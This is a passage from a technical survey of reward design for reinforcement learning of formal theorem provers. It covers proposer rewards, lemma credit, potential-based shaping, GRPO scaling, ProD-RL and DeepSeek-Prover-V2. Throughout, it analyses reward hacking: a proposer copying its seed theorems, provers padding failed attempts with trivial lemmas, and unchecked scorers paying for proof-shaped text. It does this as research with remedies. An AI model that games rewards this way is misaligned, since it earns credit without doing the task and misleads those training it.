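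*CompassPlay* estimates the effect of the trial training instead of running it. Let *g* be the gradient of the solver's loss on verified proofs of the new statement, and let *g*ref be the gradient on a reference proof. A small training step of size η on the new proofs lowers the reference loss by about η times the inner product of *g* and *g*ref. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is high when training on the new proofs would change the model in much the same way as training on the reference proof. Only statements that the solver proves in some but not all attempts can earn this reward, and the Lean version also excludes the easiest of these.

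In the Lean experiments, the reference was the proof of the seed theorem, and the proposer, which could see the seed, learned to copy it. By round 75, 96% of eligible conjectures shared nearly all their tokens with their seeds, compared with less than 1% under the plain 1 − *s* reward from round 40. An audit that ignored naming differences found that 77.5% were pure renamings. All of these copies had met the pass-rate conditions, which is direct evidence that such conditions don't prevent repetition.

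The remedy was to multiply the reward by 1 − *J*, where *J* measures the overlap between the tokens of the conjecture and those of the seed. Copying fell below 0.5%, and pure renamings to 1.0%. The proposer could have tried to lower *J* by renaming variables, but the audit suggests that it rarely did. An ablation compared the parts of the reward on 3,323 target theorems:

| Proposer reward | Copies at round 115 | Average extra targets proved, relative to 1 − *s* |
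|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment only | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Both | 0% | +13.6 |

The novelty factor clearly stopped the copying, but its effect on proving is much less certain. After 150 rounds, the combined reward had led to 2,031 proved targets and the 1 − *s* reward to 2,010, although the combined reward reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time. Each method had only one run, and the differences in targets proved are tiny relative to the totals. The novelty-only result does suggest that avoiding copies isn't enough to make practice useful.

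In the coding experiments, the proposer's prompts never included the reference problems, which removed the easiest way to copy them. Gradient alignment without a novelty factor beat the difficulty reward by an average of 1.5 percentage points on coding tests over three runs.

Comparing each conjecture with its own seed can't prevent the whole collection from concentrating in one area of mathematics. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, address this by treating theorems as points in a network, with links between theorems that are about equally hard for any prover of a given type. They prove that a proposer that moves randomly along these links can make the number of provable theorems grow exponentially if the network is well connected and training generalizes as they assume. But those theorems could all be minor variations, such as increasingly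 complicated arithmetic.

Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within τ links of something the prover can already prove. Two provers that each know six theorems get different counts if one prover's theorems are all in one cluster and the other's are spread over two. Their improved proposer chooses neighbouring theorems that lead to different parts of the network. Using this proposer in practice would require a reliable way to find a theorem's neighbours, which the theory assumes is available.

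### Variants of a single target

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes test-time reinforcement learning, which AlphaProof uses to work on one theorem that somebody wants proved. Starting from a specific theorem avoids the question of what is worth proving in general. AlphaProof gathers variants of the target theorem, adds the target itself, and trains on this set alone instead of its usual 80 million statements. It may be able to prove a simpler variant when it can't yet prove the target, and that proof may contain a step that the target needs.

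AlphaProof can still waste computation on irrelevant or padded variants, and it could become very good at proving them without getting closer to proving the target. But the run succeeds only if the kernel accepts a proof of the original theorem. AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 IMO, including the hardest one, but that result doesn't show how much the variants contributed. The method also needs new training for every target, whereas STP uses its conjectures to train one prover for general use.

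## When an added reward changes which behaviour is best

In the methods described so far, a prover earns a reward only for an accepted proof. Many designers add an auxiliary reward, for example for each lemma proved in a failed attempt. Training then favours the behaviour that earns the most in total, which may not be the behaviour that proves the most theorems.

### A test to apply first

A designer can check for this problem before training by listing the ways a model could behave during an attempt, including ways that ignore the theorem. For each, the designer estimates the chance *p* that Lean accepts the proof and the average auxiliary reward *B*. With an outcome reward of 1 for an accepted proof, the expected total reward is *p* + *B*.

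Suppose behaviour 1 proves the theorem more often than behaviour 2. The auxiliary reward makes behaviour 2 the better choice if

$$B_2-B_1>p_1-p_2$$

The right-hand side is a difference between probabilities, and on a hard theorem it may be only a few hundredths. An auxiliary reward of 0.1 or 0.5 may therefore be too large, even though it is less than the 1 that a proof earns.

The result also depends on when the model can collect the extra reward:

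| Placement | When the model collects it | Can it change the best behaviour? | Does it separate failed attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit on failure | Even if Lean never accepts a proof | Yes, and the model may give up on the theorem | Yes |
| Bonus on success | Only with an accepted proof | Yes, but only in favour of another way of proving the theorem | No |
| Potential-based shaping | At every step, with repayment at the end | No | Step by step, but not in total |

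The worked examples below use invented numbers and don't describe any real prover.

### Credit on failure: twelve trivial lemmas

Suppose a prover earns 1 for an accepted proof and 0.1 for every lemma that Lean accepts, with no limit on the total reward for lemmas. Responses have a maximum length, so assume there is room for a batch of lemmas or an attempt at the theorem, but not both. Twelve trivial lemmas, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, earn 1.2, while a direct proof of the theorem earns 1. The prover therefore earns more by writing lemmas, even if it could prove the theorem every time.

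Reducing the reward for easy items doesn't necessarily help, because there can be so many of them. *Beyond Binary* (2026) gives an example from programming, where a model earns partial credit for each test its program passes. There are 100 easy tests, which 95% of attempts pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20% pass. Even with a lower weight on each easy test, a program that does well on the easy tests earns more than one that makes progress on the hard ones. The proposed correction also reduces a test's weight when many other tests have a similar pass rate.

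A simpler repair is to cap lemma credit at 0.5, so that no failed attempt can earn as much as a proof. But five trivial lemmas still earn 0.5 for certain, while a serious attempt with a 5% chance of success earns 0.05 on average, or 0.25 if it also always proves two useful lemmas.

If the serious attempt earns no lemma credit, it has the higher expected reward only when the cap on that credit is below 0.05. On a theorem with a 0.1% chance of success, the cap would have to be below 0.001. Credit on failure is therefore most likely to mislead the model on very hard theorems, the ones designers introduce it for.

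The cap does help if a response has room for both the trivial lemmas and an attempt at the theorem. Once the model has collected its 0.5, it can gain more only by trying to prove the theorem, so the lemmas merely waste some of the response's length.

### Bonus on success: a short proof that fails more often

Suppose an accepted proof earns 1 and a short accepted proof earns 1.5. The model can write a long proof that succeeds 90% of the time or try a short one that succeeds 70% of the time. The long proof earns 0.9 on average and the short one 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. Training will favour the short proof and lower the pass rate from 90% to 70%, although every proof that earns a reward is valid. A bonus of less than about 0.28 would have kept the long proof's average reward higher.

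The possible damage has a limit here. Let *P* be the highest success rate the model could achieve and *b* the largest bonus. The most successful behaviour earns at least *P*, and a behaviour with success rate *p* earns at most (1 + *b*)*p*. The best-paid behaviour must therefore have

$$p\ge\frac{P}{1+b}$$

A bonus of up to 0.5 can reduce a 90% success rate to 60% at worst, provided the model can't fool the final check, whereas lemma credit can reduce it to zero.

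This is a good reason to replace credit for failed attempts with a bonus for successful ones where possible. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, models often concentrate on the easy one whatever weights the designer sets. In their experiments on math problems, the model had to answer correctly and keep its response short. Rewarding short responses only when the answer was right gave better accuracy than increasing the weight on accuracy. The drawback is that when every attempt in a group fails, the group again earns nothing.

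### Potential-based shaping

An older approach keeps rewards for intermediate steps but takes them back when the model undoes its progress. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the need for this with a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. Their program, which was learning to ride a simulated bicycle, was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. A prover that alternates `intro` and `revert` to collect tactic rewards likewise earns reward without making progress.

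Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed giving each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential. For a prover, a state is a partial proof together with its open goals. A step from *s* to *s′* then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and `intro` raises the potential by 0.1, `revert` lowers it by 0.1, so the loop earns nothing.

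Ng and colleagues proved that a policy, or rule for choosing the next step, is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. They also proved that a shaping reward of any other form can change the optimal policy in some problems. Klassen adds that potential-based shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, which matters more in practice because training rarely finds an optimal one.

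### Why the potential must be fixed at the end

A proof attempt eventually stops, either because the proof is complete or because the model gives up or runs out of budget. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the guarantee then needs another condition. Let an attempt pass through the states *s*₀ to *s*_N, and let *U* be its total reward before shaping. With shaping, the total is

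$$\begin{aligned}
U_\Phi&=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\bigl(R(s_i)+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\bigr)\\
&=U+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)
\end{aligned}$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Φ(*s*₀) is the same for every attempt at the theorem, so only Φ(*s*_N), which depends on where the attempt stops, can change how the attempts rank.

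In Grześ's example, a program can finish in one of two places. The better one has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the worse one has no reward but a potential of 1,000. With γ close to 1, finishing in the better place is worth about 110 and finishing in the worse one about 1,000, so the shaping reward makes the worse place the best choice. Leaving out the shaping reward for the last step doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the end can also have misleading potentials.

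Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, including when it runs out of time. The same state can keep its usual potential in attempts that continue past it. (If γ is 1, any fixed value would do, as long as it is the same for every ending.)

The lemma example shows what this condition does. Let γ be 1 and let the potential be 0.1 for each lemma proved so far. Without the end condition, a failed attempt with twelve trivial lemmas keeps its 1.2, so the potential has become ordinary credit on failure. With the condition, the attempt repays the credit. Two attempts that each prove three lemmas would earn:

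| Event | Failed attempt | Successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Three lemmas proved | +0.1 each | +0.1 each |
| Attempt ends | −0.3 | 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 |
| Total | 0 | 1 |

Each attempt's total reward is exactly its outcome reward, so the shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best. But it also has no effect on the usual form of GRPO, which gives each attempt one advantage based on its total. If all eight attempts fail, their totals are equal and every advantage is still 0.

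Potential-based shaping can therefore help only an algorithm that learns from the rewards of individual steps. Several such algorithms keep Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from each action in each state. For these algorithms, Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potential added to its Q-values. Shaping therefore gives the learner a head start if the potential is good, but the learner has to correct its estimates if the potential is bad.

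Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the highest expected reward obtainable from each state. For a prover with an outcome reward, that is the chance of completing the proof from that state, which nobody knows in advance. Ng and colleagues tried a rougher potential in a grid world where a program had to collect numbered flags in order. They based it partly on the number of flags collected so far. A designer might count proved lemmas in the same way. Kim and Yun offer a similar interpretation of their rewards for individual tactics, but claim no formal guarantee.

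### How GRPO enlarges a small credit

The examples so far concern total rewards. GRPO adds a problem of its own, because dividing by the standard deviation can make a tiny credit count as much as a proof. To see why the size of the credit doesn't matter, suppose all *G* attempts at a theorem fail, but one earns a small credit *c*. The mean is *c*/*G* and the standard deviation is *c*√(*G* − 1)/*G*, so the advantage of that attempt is

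$$\frac{c-c/G}{c\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\sqrt{G-1}$$

The credit *c* cancels out, so with eight attempts the advantage is √7, or about 2.65, whether *c* is 0.5 or 0.0005. A lone accepted proof gets the same advantage. Reducing the credit makes no difference until *c* is small enough for the constant that implementations add to the denominator to matter.

The division has a fairly mild effect on 0/1 rewards. When one attempt in eight succeeds, it enlarges the advantage nearly threefold, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For a single credit of 0.05, it enlarges the advantage about 60-fold.

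A small credit does work as intended when the group also contains a success. If one attempt earns 1, another earns 0.05 and six earn nothing, their advantages are about 2.64, −0.25 and −0.40. But such groups are rare on hard theorems. At a 1% success rate, for every group of eight with a success, there could be about twelve without one in which lemma credit determines, at full strength, what the model learns.

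Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed the effect in language models carrying out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. The model earned 10 for completing a task and, at each step, 0.1 times the change in its score for predicting what it would observe next. With the usual division, a 4-billion-parameter model ended at about 1% success, compared with 49.5% without the prediction reward. It had learned to predict its surroundings perfectly by staying in predictable situations. Cutting the coefficient to 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse, but leaving out the division did, and success reached 51.6%.

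This prediction reward looks like potential-based shaping, but its potential depended on the model's own predictions, and the theorem doesn't cover such potentials. The reward could change an attempt's total reward by at most 0.1, but the software calculated the standard deviation over individual steps, before the gains and losses within an attempt had cancelled out.

Such a collapse isn't inevitable. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studied a recommendation system that earned fractional rewards according to how many people had named an item. Training with these fractional rewards went badly wrong in one run, but a different model trained normally once the system also controlled the length of its lists. A reward is more dangerous if the model can easily collect it without doing the task, as with the trivial lemmas. In Wang's tests, random rewards that the model couldn't influence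 lowered success to 23.4% but didn't cause a complete collapse.

### When biased credit may be worth having

Partial credit might still help when a model never proves a theorem. The model learns nothing from the outcome reward in that case, and misleading credit can't lower a success rate of zero. Partial credit might get the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, and it could then learn from the outcome reward.

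Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, give the best evidence for this. They used a family of puzzles in which a model writes small programs in an invented language. The starting model solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. They then compared three rewards:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Only for passing every test | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Early progress, then a plateau with less than 0.01% of programs fully correct |
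| Share of tests passed, then only for passing every test | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Partial credit was necessary here, but the model learned to solve the puzzles only after that credit was removed.

The same idea did not help on ordinary programming problems. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward in four combinations of model and training algorithm. In the main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning, but the advantage faded. At the end of training, pass@16 was 1.7 to 2.3 percentage points lower with partial credit in all four comparisons. Switching to the all-or-nothing reward after a third of the training brought the main model level with one trained on that reward throughout.

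Li and colleagues explain that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A crude program can pass most tests, while one with a single small mistake can fail many. When no attempt is fully correct, the updates from different partial solutions also tend to cancel out.

The models' starting points explain part of the disagreement, since Li and colleagues' models could already solve many of their problems. But partial credit did little for the harder problems either. The two rewards led to different results on only 97 of 3,521 training tasks, and both models failed on 774. Sun and colleagues' puzzles all belonged to one family, so a strategy that solved one could solve the rest. A typical collection of theorems is probably more like Li and colleagues' varied programming problems.

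In mathematics, added rewards have also shown little benefit for models that are already learning. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) covers 43 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model with dense rewards, which score parts of a response as well as its outcome. On average, no setting improved the model more than the outcome reward alone. In a smaller model trained on competition problems, three settings that gave dense rewards low weights ended within 3 percentage points of the outcome reward, and high weights reduced performance.

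The case for giving credit to failed attempts is therefore strongest when almost no attempts succeed, and it weakens as soon as some do. None of these experiments used a proof assistant, and a proved lemma may be a better sign of progress than a passed test.

### Ranking success first

One remedy is to reward every accepted proof more than any failed attempt. Twelve lemmas can then no longer outscore a proof, but capped partial credit can still be worth more than a 5% chance of one. A strict ranking therefore has to apply to behaviours as well as individual attempts, comparing behaviours by how often they succeed and using partial credit only to break ties. A weighted sum produces this ranking only if the partial credit is smaller than any difference in success rates that the designer cares about.

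Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, change the advantage instead. In GRPO, a failed attempt gets a positive advantage whenever it is better than the group's average, even without the division by the standard deviation. In one early training batch, 18% of attempts were failures that GRPO would have reinforced. Garg and colleagues replace the average with

$$\max(\text{threshold},\ \text{group average})$$

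where the threshold is the lowest reward for a correct response. A prover might earn 1 for a proof and between −1 and −0.5 for a failure, depending on its lemmas, with a threshold of 0. No failure could then have a positive advantage, although the best failures would get a milder penalty than the worst.

Garg and colleagues tested this method on models that judge whether solutions are correct. When trained on coding problems, a model did slightly worse on coding than one trained with GRPO (87.2% against 87.8% at pass@16) and slightly better on math (90.1% against 88.8%). But the method would not remove the incentive to write trivial lemmas. If serious failures get a penalty of 1 and padded ones a penalty of 0.5, training still shifts the model towards padding.

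### Phasing the credit out

Sun and colleagues' result suggests using partial credit only at the start of training, before the model learns to rely on it. A model that already relies on it may not recover. When Wang reduced the prediction reward to zero early, while success was still rising, the model ended at 40.1%, below the 49.5% it achieved without any prediction reward. With a slower reduction, the model collapsed and didn't recover when trained without the reward.

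Under GRPO, gradually lowering the added reward's coefficient may also have less effect than a designer expects, because division by the group's standard deviation cancels the coefficient in groups where every attempt fails. Switching to the outcome reward alone in one step avoids this.

### Changing the scale of the advantages

Another remedy is to skip the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed for other reasons. In the group of eight, a lone credit of 0.05 then gets an advantage of 0.044 and a lone success gets 0.875, which keeps the designer's intended ratio of 1 to 20.

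A drawback of removing the division is that rare successes get less weight. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the size of an update for 0/1 rewards is proportional to the standard deviation with the division and to the square of the standard deviation without it. Li and colleagues suggest that the division may explain why partial credit sped up early learning with GRPO but had less effect with an algorithm that doesn't use the division.

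Other schemes keep some scaling. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* describes dividing by a standard deviation calculated over the whole batch, so that a group of near-identical failures isn't scaled by its own standard deviation. Liu and colleagues scale each reward separately within the group and then apply the designer's weights. A lone lemma credit with a weight of 0.05 would get about 0.13 at that stage, instead of 2.65. When Wang tried a similar scheme, the model didn't collapse, but it reached only 31.2% success.

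All these schemes limit how strongly a small credit affects GRPO's updates. They don't change the expected total rewards, so if five trivial lemmas earn more than a serious attempt, the reward still favours writing the lemmas.

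## Partial credit for proved subgoals and lemmas

Lemmas are an obvious basis for partial credit because a proof assistant can check each one separately. If a model fails to prove a theorem but proves two of the three lemmas it planned to use, the kernel can verify those two proofs, but not whether the lemmas are progress toward proving the theorem.

Writing lemmas can also make a model more likely to complete a long proof. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, points out that a model's chance of writing a whole proof falls exponentially with the proof's length. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time. It then has a 13% chance of completing a 40-step proof in one attempt, and a 67% chance of completing it at least once in eight attempts. If the model splits the proof into four ten-step lemmas and makes eight attempts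 at each, it writes the same number of steps, but its chance of proving all four is 99.7%. This assumes that the model already has the right four lemmas, and finding them is often the hard part.

### One theorem and two lemmas

The Lean code below sketches a proof that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every integer *n*. The symbol `∣` means "divides", and `have` introduces a subgoal.

```
theorem six_dvd (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n^3 - n := by
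  have h2 : 2 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
  omega
```

Both subgoals still lack proofs. The last line uses `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, to prove the theorem from the two subgoals. If the model then proves `h2` but not `h3`, the outcome reward is 0, and a designer who wants to reward the proof of `h2` has to decide what to reinforce.

One option is to add credit to the reward for the whole attempt, say 0.5 for proving one lemma out of two. GRPO then reinforces every token in the attempt, including those that stated the lemmas, so the model learns to propose whatever it can prove. Another option is to treat `h2` as a theorem in its own right and train the model only on its proof. The model gets better at proving such lemmas but gets no direct reward for proposing this one. Only the first option rewards the model for proposing a batch of twelve trivial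 lemmas.

### How ProD-RL assigns credit

Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024) chose the second option for ProD-RL, the method they present in *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*. The model works in Isabelle and can state new lemmas in the middle of a proof. It then tries to prove those lemmas, and may state more in the process. The result is a tree with the theorem at the root and each lemma below the proof that uses it.

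Each training round starts from 5,000 theorems and goes as follows:

1. The model writes a proof of each theorem. For the half of the batch where it is most inclined to propose lemmas, the program forces it to do so, which makes it explore more.
2. The model tries to prove the proposed lemmas, down to a fixed depth. Wherever it proposed lemmas, it also attempts a direct proof without them.
3. Isabelle checks each proof on the assumption that the lemmas in it are true. Dong and colleagues call a proof that passes "locally correct". It is "globally correct" if the lemmas also have proofs, all the way down the tree.
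4. The program discards a proof if one of its lemmas directly implies the theorem, for example by restating it. It also deletes any lemma that the proof doesn't need.
5. Every globally correct theorem or lemma gets a reward of 1, even if the theorem above it failed.

In the divisibility example, `h2` gets 1, while `h3` and the theorem get 0. The theorem's proof is still locally correct, since it would work if `h3` had a proof.

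The 0/1 rewards don't directly set how strongly the model trains on each proof. Dong and colleagues use them to train a second model, *V*, which estimates the chance that the prover can prove a given statement. A locally correct proof of length *h* that relies on lemmas *l*₁ to *l*ₖ then gets the training weight

$$w=\gamma^{h}\prod_{i=1}^{k}V(l_i),\qquad \gamma=e^{-0.0005}$$

A proof that is not locally correct gets a weight of 0. If *V* gives `h2` a 90% chance and `h3` a 30% chance, the theorem's proof gets a weight of about 0.27, before a small reduction for length. The prover therefore learns something from a sensible split that it can't yet complete.

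A lemma with a direct proof has no *V* terms, so its weight depends only on length. If length is counted in tokens, a 20-token proof has a weight of 0.99 and a 1,000-token proof has a weight of 0.61. The length factor encourages concise proofs, but it also gives the most weight to the lemmas most likely to be trivial.

### What ProD-RL's results show

Dong and colleagues trained Llemma, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, on the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), a large Isabelle library. AFP authors often prove helper lemmas just before the theorem that needs them, and earlier tests let provers use these. Dong and colleagues removed these lemmas, so the model had to generate its own. They also made sure no training file relied on a test file. Together these changes lowered one model's pass@4 from 45.7% to 35.7%.

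They compared four models, all without access to the helper lemmas at test time. "AFP 2023" contains files that authors submitted after the cutoff date of Llemma's training data:

| Model | AFP test, pass@16 | AFP 2023, pass@16 | miniF2F test, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lemma proposals, example proofs only | 43.4% | 39.4% | 40.6% |
| No lemma proposals, then reinforcement learning | 42.4% | 37.7% | 38.9% |
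| Lemma proposals, example proofs only | 40.8% | 36.5% | 39.3% |
| Lemma proposals, then reinforcement learning (ProD-RL) | 45.5% | 39.5% | 39.3% |

ProD-RL scored 4.7 percentage points higher on the AFP test than the model it started from. But that model, which had learned to propose lemmas from examples, did worse than one that never proposed any. Dong and colleagues suggest that learning to propose lemmas may have interfered with learning direct proofs. Compared with the stronger model, ProD-RL gained 2.1 points on the AFP test, or about 90 of 4,300 theorems. It gained 0.1 points on AFP 2023, about two theorems, and did worse on miniF2F.

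The gains also came mostly from theorems whose human proofs had a shallow tree of lemmas. On theorems with deeper trees, where splitting the proof should matter most, both approaches had low success rates. The miniF2F result is easier to explain, because the model failed to propose meaningful lemmas there and many competition problems may not need any.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit, because the baselines without lemmas differ from ProD-RL both in how they write proofs and in what they learn from. A better comparison would be a model that proposes lemmas but trains only on the trees of theorems it has fully proved, and Dong and colleagues don't include one.

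ProD-RL clearly did produce extra training material. Lemmas from outside the dataset made up 37.7% of the proved statements stored for training. The workshop paper similarly describes generated lemmas as a source of synthetic data. It reports that reinforcement learning can train a 7-billion-parameter model to split Lean proofs, and that working with lemmas gets training past plateaus and needs fewer samples than writing whole proofs. Both results fit the idea that lemmas help mainly as extra practice problems.

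### Subgoals as practice problems in DeepSeek-Prover-V2

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, use subgoals explicitly in this way. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, first works out a proof in ordinary language and writes a Lean sketch much like the one above, with `sorry` in place of each subgoal's proof. A program then turns each subgoal into two new theorems. For `h3` they would be:

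```
theorem h3_alone (n : ℤ) : 3 ∣ n^3 - n
theorem h3_given_h2 (n : ℤ) (h2 : 2 ∣ n^3 - n) : 3 ∣ n^3 - n
```

The second version includes the earlier subgoals in the sketch as assumptions. Both versions are added to the problems that a 7-billion-parameter prover attempts during expert iteration. If the prover proves every subgoal with the earlier ones as assumptions, the program combines these proofs into a proof of the original theorem.

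Attempts at the original theorem earn no partial credit here. The prover trains on a proof of `h3_alone` because that proof fully solves its own problem. The risk, as with any selected problem, is that the model spends its time on valid proofs of unhelpful statements.

The version with assumptions can also bring back the problem of contradictory hypotheses. Suppose the sketch wrongly claimed, as its first subgoal, that *n*³ − *n* is always odd. The prover could then prove every later subgoal from this false assumption and would train on those proofs. It could never assemble a proof of the original theorem, though, because the false subgoal would remain unproved. The version without assumptions avoids this problem but is often harder to prove.

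Ren and colleagues also collected problems that the small prover couldn't solve directly but whose subgoals it could all prove. They joined the subgoal proofs and added DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, which gave them several hundred examples of a plan followed by a complete proof. They used these examples to prepare a 671-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning.

The small prover, with DeepSeek-V3 writing the sketches, solved 90.2% of the miniF2F validation problems, but those problems were part of the training curriculum. On the separate miniF2F test set, the large model reached 82.4% with 32 attempts per problem. That result reflects a much larger model, more data and long reasoning as well as the subgoals, and Ren and colleagues don't measure each contribution separately.

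### Rewards for keeping to a plan

During reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues mainly used a 0/1 reward. But they noticed that the model often planned one set of lemmas in its reasoning and then wrote a proof with a different structure, so early in training they added a consistency reward that penalized proofs for leaving out any planned `have` statement. They report that this made proofs more accurate, especially for complex theorems, but they give no figures.

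A model could satisfy this reward by stating every planned subgoal and then ignoring some of them, or by planning only subgoals that are easy to include. The penalty for leaving out a planned fact could also lead the model to keep one after noticing halfway through that `omega` doesn't need it. Using the reward only at the start of training limits both problems.

Ren and colleagues contrast their starting data with Kimina-Prover's, which was built in the opposite direction. Kimina-Prover's developers began with complete formal proofs and had a general-purpose model reconstruct the reasoning behind them, so the plan had to fit an existing proof.

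*Seed-Prover* (2025), which describes a prover from ByteDance, uses a weaker structural reward. The model receives 1 for proving the statement and 0 otherwise, with a formatting penalty, whose size the paper doesn't give, to encourage it to write lemmas before attempting the main theorem. The paper's example of the preferred format proves 1 + 2 = 3 using two lemmas, 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3. Though only an illustration, it shows that a proof can have the right format without the lemmas making anything easier.

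This format lets Lean check each lemma separately, so the system can store proved lemmas and combine those from different attempts. Seed-Prover fully proved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, but the paper attributes this result to the system as a whole, including days of computation on some problems.

Ji and colleagues tested another structural measure, a bonus based on how each tactic changes the number of open goals. The model could earn the bonus only if its proof was accepted. Adding the bonus led to slightly worse results than using the pass-or-fail reward alone. The number of open goals is a crude measure of progress, because splitting "X and Y" into two goals increases it even when that is the right step.

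Structural rewards become much worse if nothing checks the proof. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek-Prover-V2 Reward Functions* documents scoring functions that the company says are based on Ren and colleagues' paper. An incomplete proof containing `sorry` scores 0.1 to 0.4, depending on the number of tactics, and a complete one starts at 0.5. Subgoals can add as much as 0.3, and nested structure as much as 0.2. The documentation mentions no step that runs Lean, and basic use requires only the company's Python package.

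In one of its examples, a response with a score of 0.85 claims that the numbers in `range n` add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. In Lean's library, `range n` stops at *n* − 1, so for *n* = 1 the sum is 0 while the formula gives 1. The theorem is therefore false and has no valid proof. The response also uses Lean 3 syntax, which Lean 4 rejects. A model trained on this score could collect most of the reward by writing text that looks like a well-organized proof.

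### Lemmas that earn credit without helping

Even when Lean checks every lemma, the credit can be empty. The table gives examples for the theorem that 6 divides *n*³ − *n*:

| Problem | Example | Evidence from training | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial lemma | *n* + 0 = *n* | ProD-RL's lemmas were mostly simple, but not necessarily this simple | Weight lemmas by difficulty |
| Near-duplicate | 2 divides *n*³ − *n*, then 2 divides *m*³ − *m* | ProD-RL restated a lemma from its training data | Remove duplicates |
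| True but irrelevant | *n*² + 1 is positive | ProD-RL proved a new lemma for a theorem whose own proof failed | Require the proof to need the lemma |
| Split that avoids the difficulty | *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), proved; 6 divides (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), unproved | Hypothetical | Judge the split by its hardest lemma |

Dong and colleagues found the ProD-RL cases by inspecting the lemmas. They don't say how common each type was or describe a model that proposed more and more empty lemmas to raise its reward. ProD-RL gives little incentive for that, because it credits a lemma's proof, not the text that proposed the lemma. These lemmas are better described as waste than as gaming, and Dong and colleagues suggest that the restated ones may even help, as a form of data augmentation.

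The incentive is much stronger when the proposer itself earns the reward. In *CompassPlay*, a proposer that could see its seed theorem eventually submitted mostly renamed copies of it. A prover that earned credit for every lemma in its own failed attempts could collect reward in a similar way.

**Requiring use.** The most direct test of a lemma's relevance is to delete it and check the proof again, as ProD-RL does. If the proof still works, the lemma gets no reward. This is better than checking whether the proof mentions the lemma, since a model can easily mention a fact it doesn't need. But an unnecessary lemma can still pass if the proof adds a needless step that depends on it. For example, a proof might rewrite *n* as *n* + 0 and then use the lemma *n* + 0 = *n* to undo the change, so deleting the lemma breaks the proof.

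A bigger limitation is that the test needs a proof that is valid when its lemmas are assumed. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, the model tried to prove that the shortest path from a point to itself has length 0. It correctly proved a lemma that no path between two points is shorter than the shortest path, but its proof of the theorem contained mistakes. There was no working proof to delete the lemma from, so ProD-RL trained on the lemma anyway. A stricter rule would give no credit in such cases, but it would also deny credit to some lemmas that a better proof would have used.

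**Removing duplicates.** Comparing text catches exact copies, and standardizing variable names catches simple renamings. Neither catches the lemma that ProD-RL restated with its hypothesis in a different place. A program could use the proof assistant to try to derive each lemma from the other, but it has to limit the effort, because any two proved statements are logically equivalent and enough effort could derive either from the other. A short time limit helps, although two unrelated trivial lemmas will still look like duplicates, which matters little for this purpose.

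**Weighting by difficulty.** A designer can make each lemma worth 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of the current model's attempts that prove it, as with the practice theorems in self-play. The lemma *n* + 0 = *n* is then worth nothing. But enough easy lemmas can still add up to more than a proof, so the total needs a cap as well. This weighting also rewards hard lemmas that are irrelevant to the theorem.

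*Seed-Prover* combines several of these measures on its hardest problems. It starts with about 5,000 conjectures on the problem and tries to prove or disprove each. It then ranks the proved lemmas by how rarely the prover succeeds on them, how long their proofs are, and how relevant a language model judges them to be. It drops the unrelated ones and those with short proofs, and gives the prover a few hundred of the rest. According to the paper, lemmas with a low proof rate are often crucial to the final proof.

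Seed-Prover uses these scores to select lemmas after training, so the model has had no chance to learn to exploit them. They might work less well as a training reward, because the model could learn to lengthen its proofs or write lemmas that merely sound relevant to the judge.

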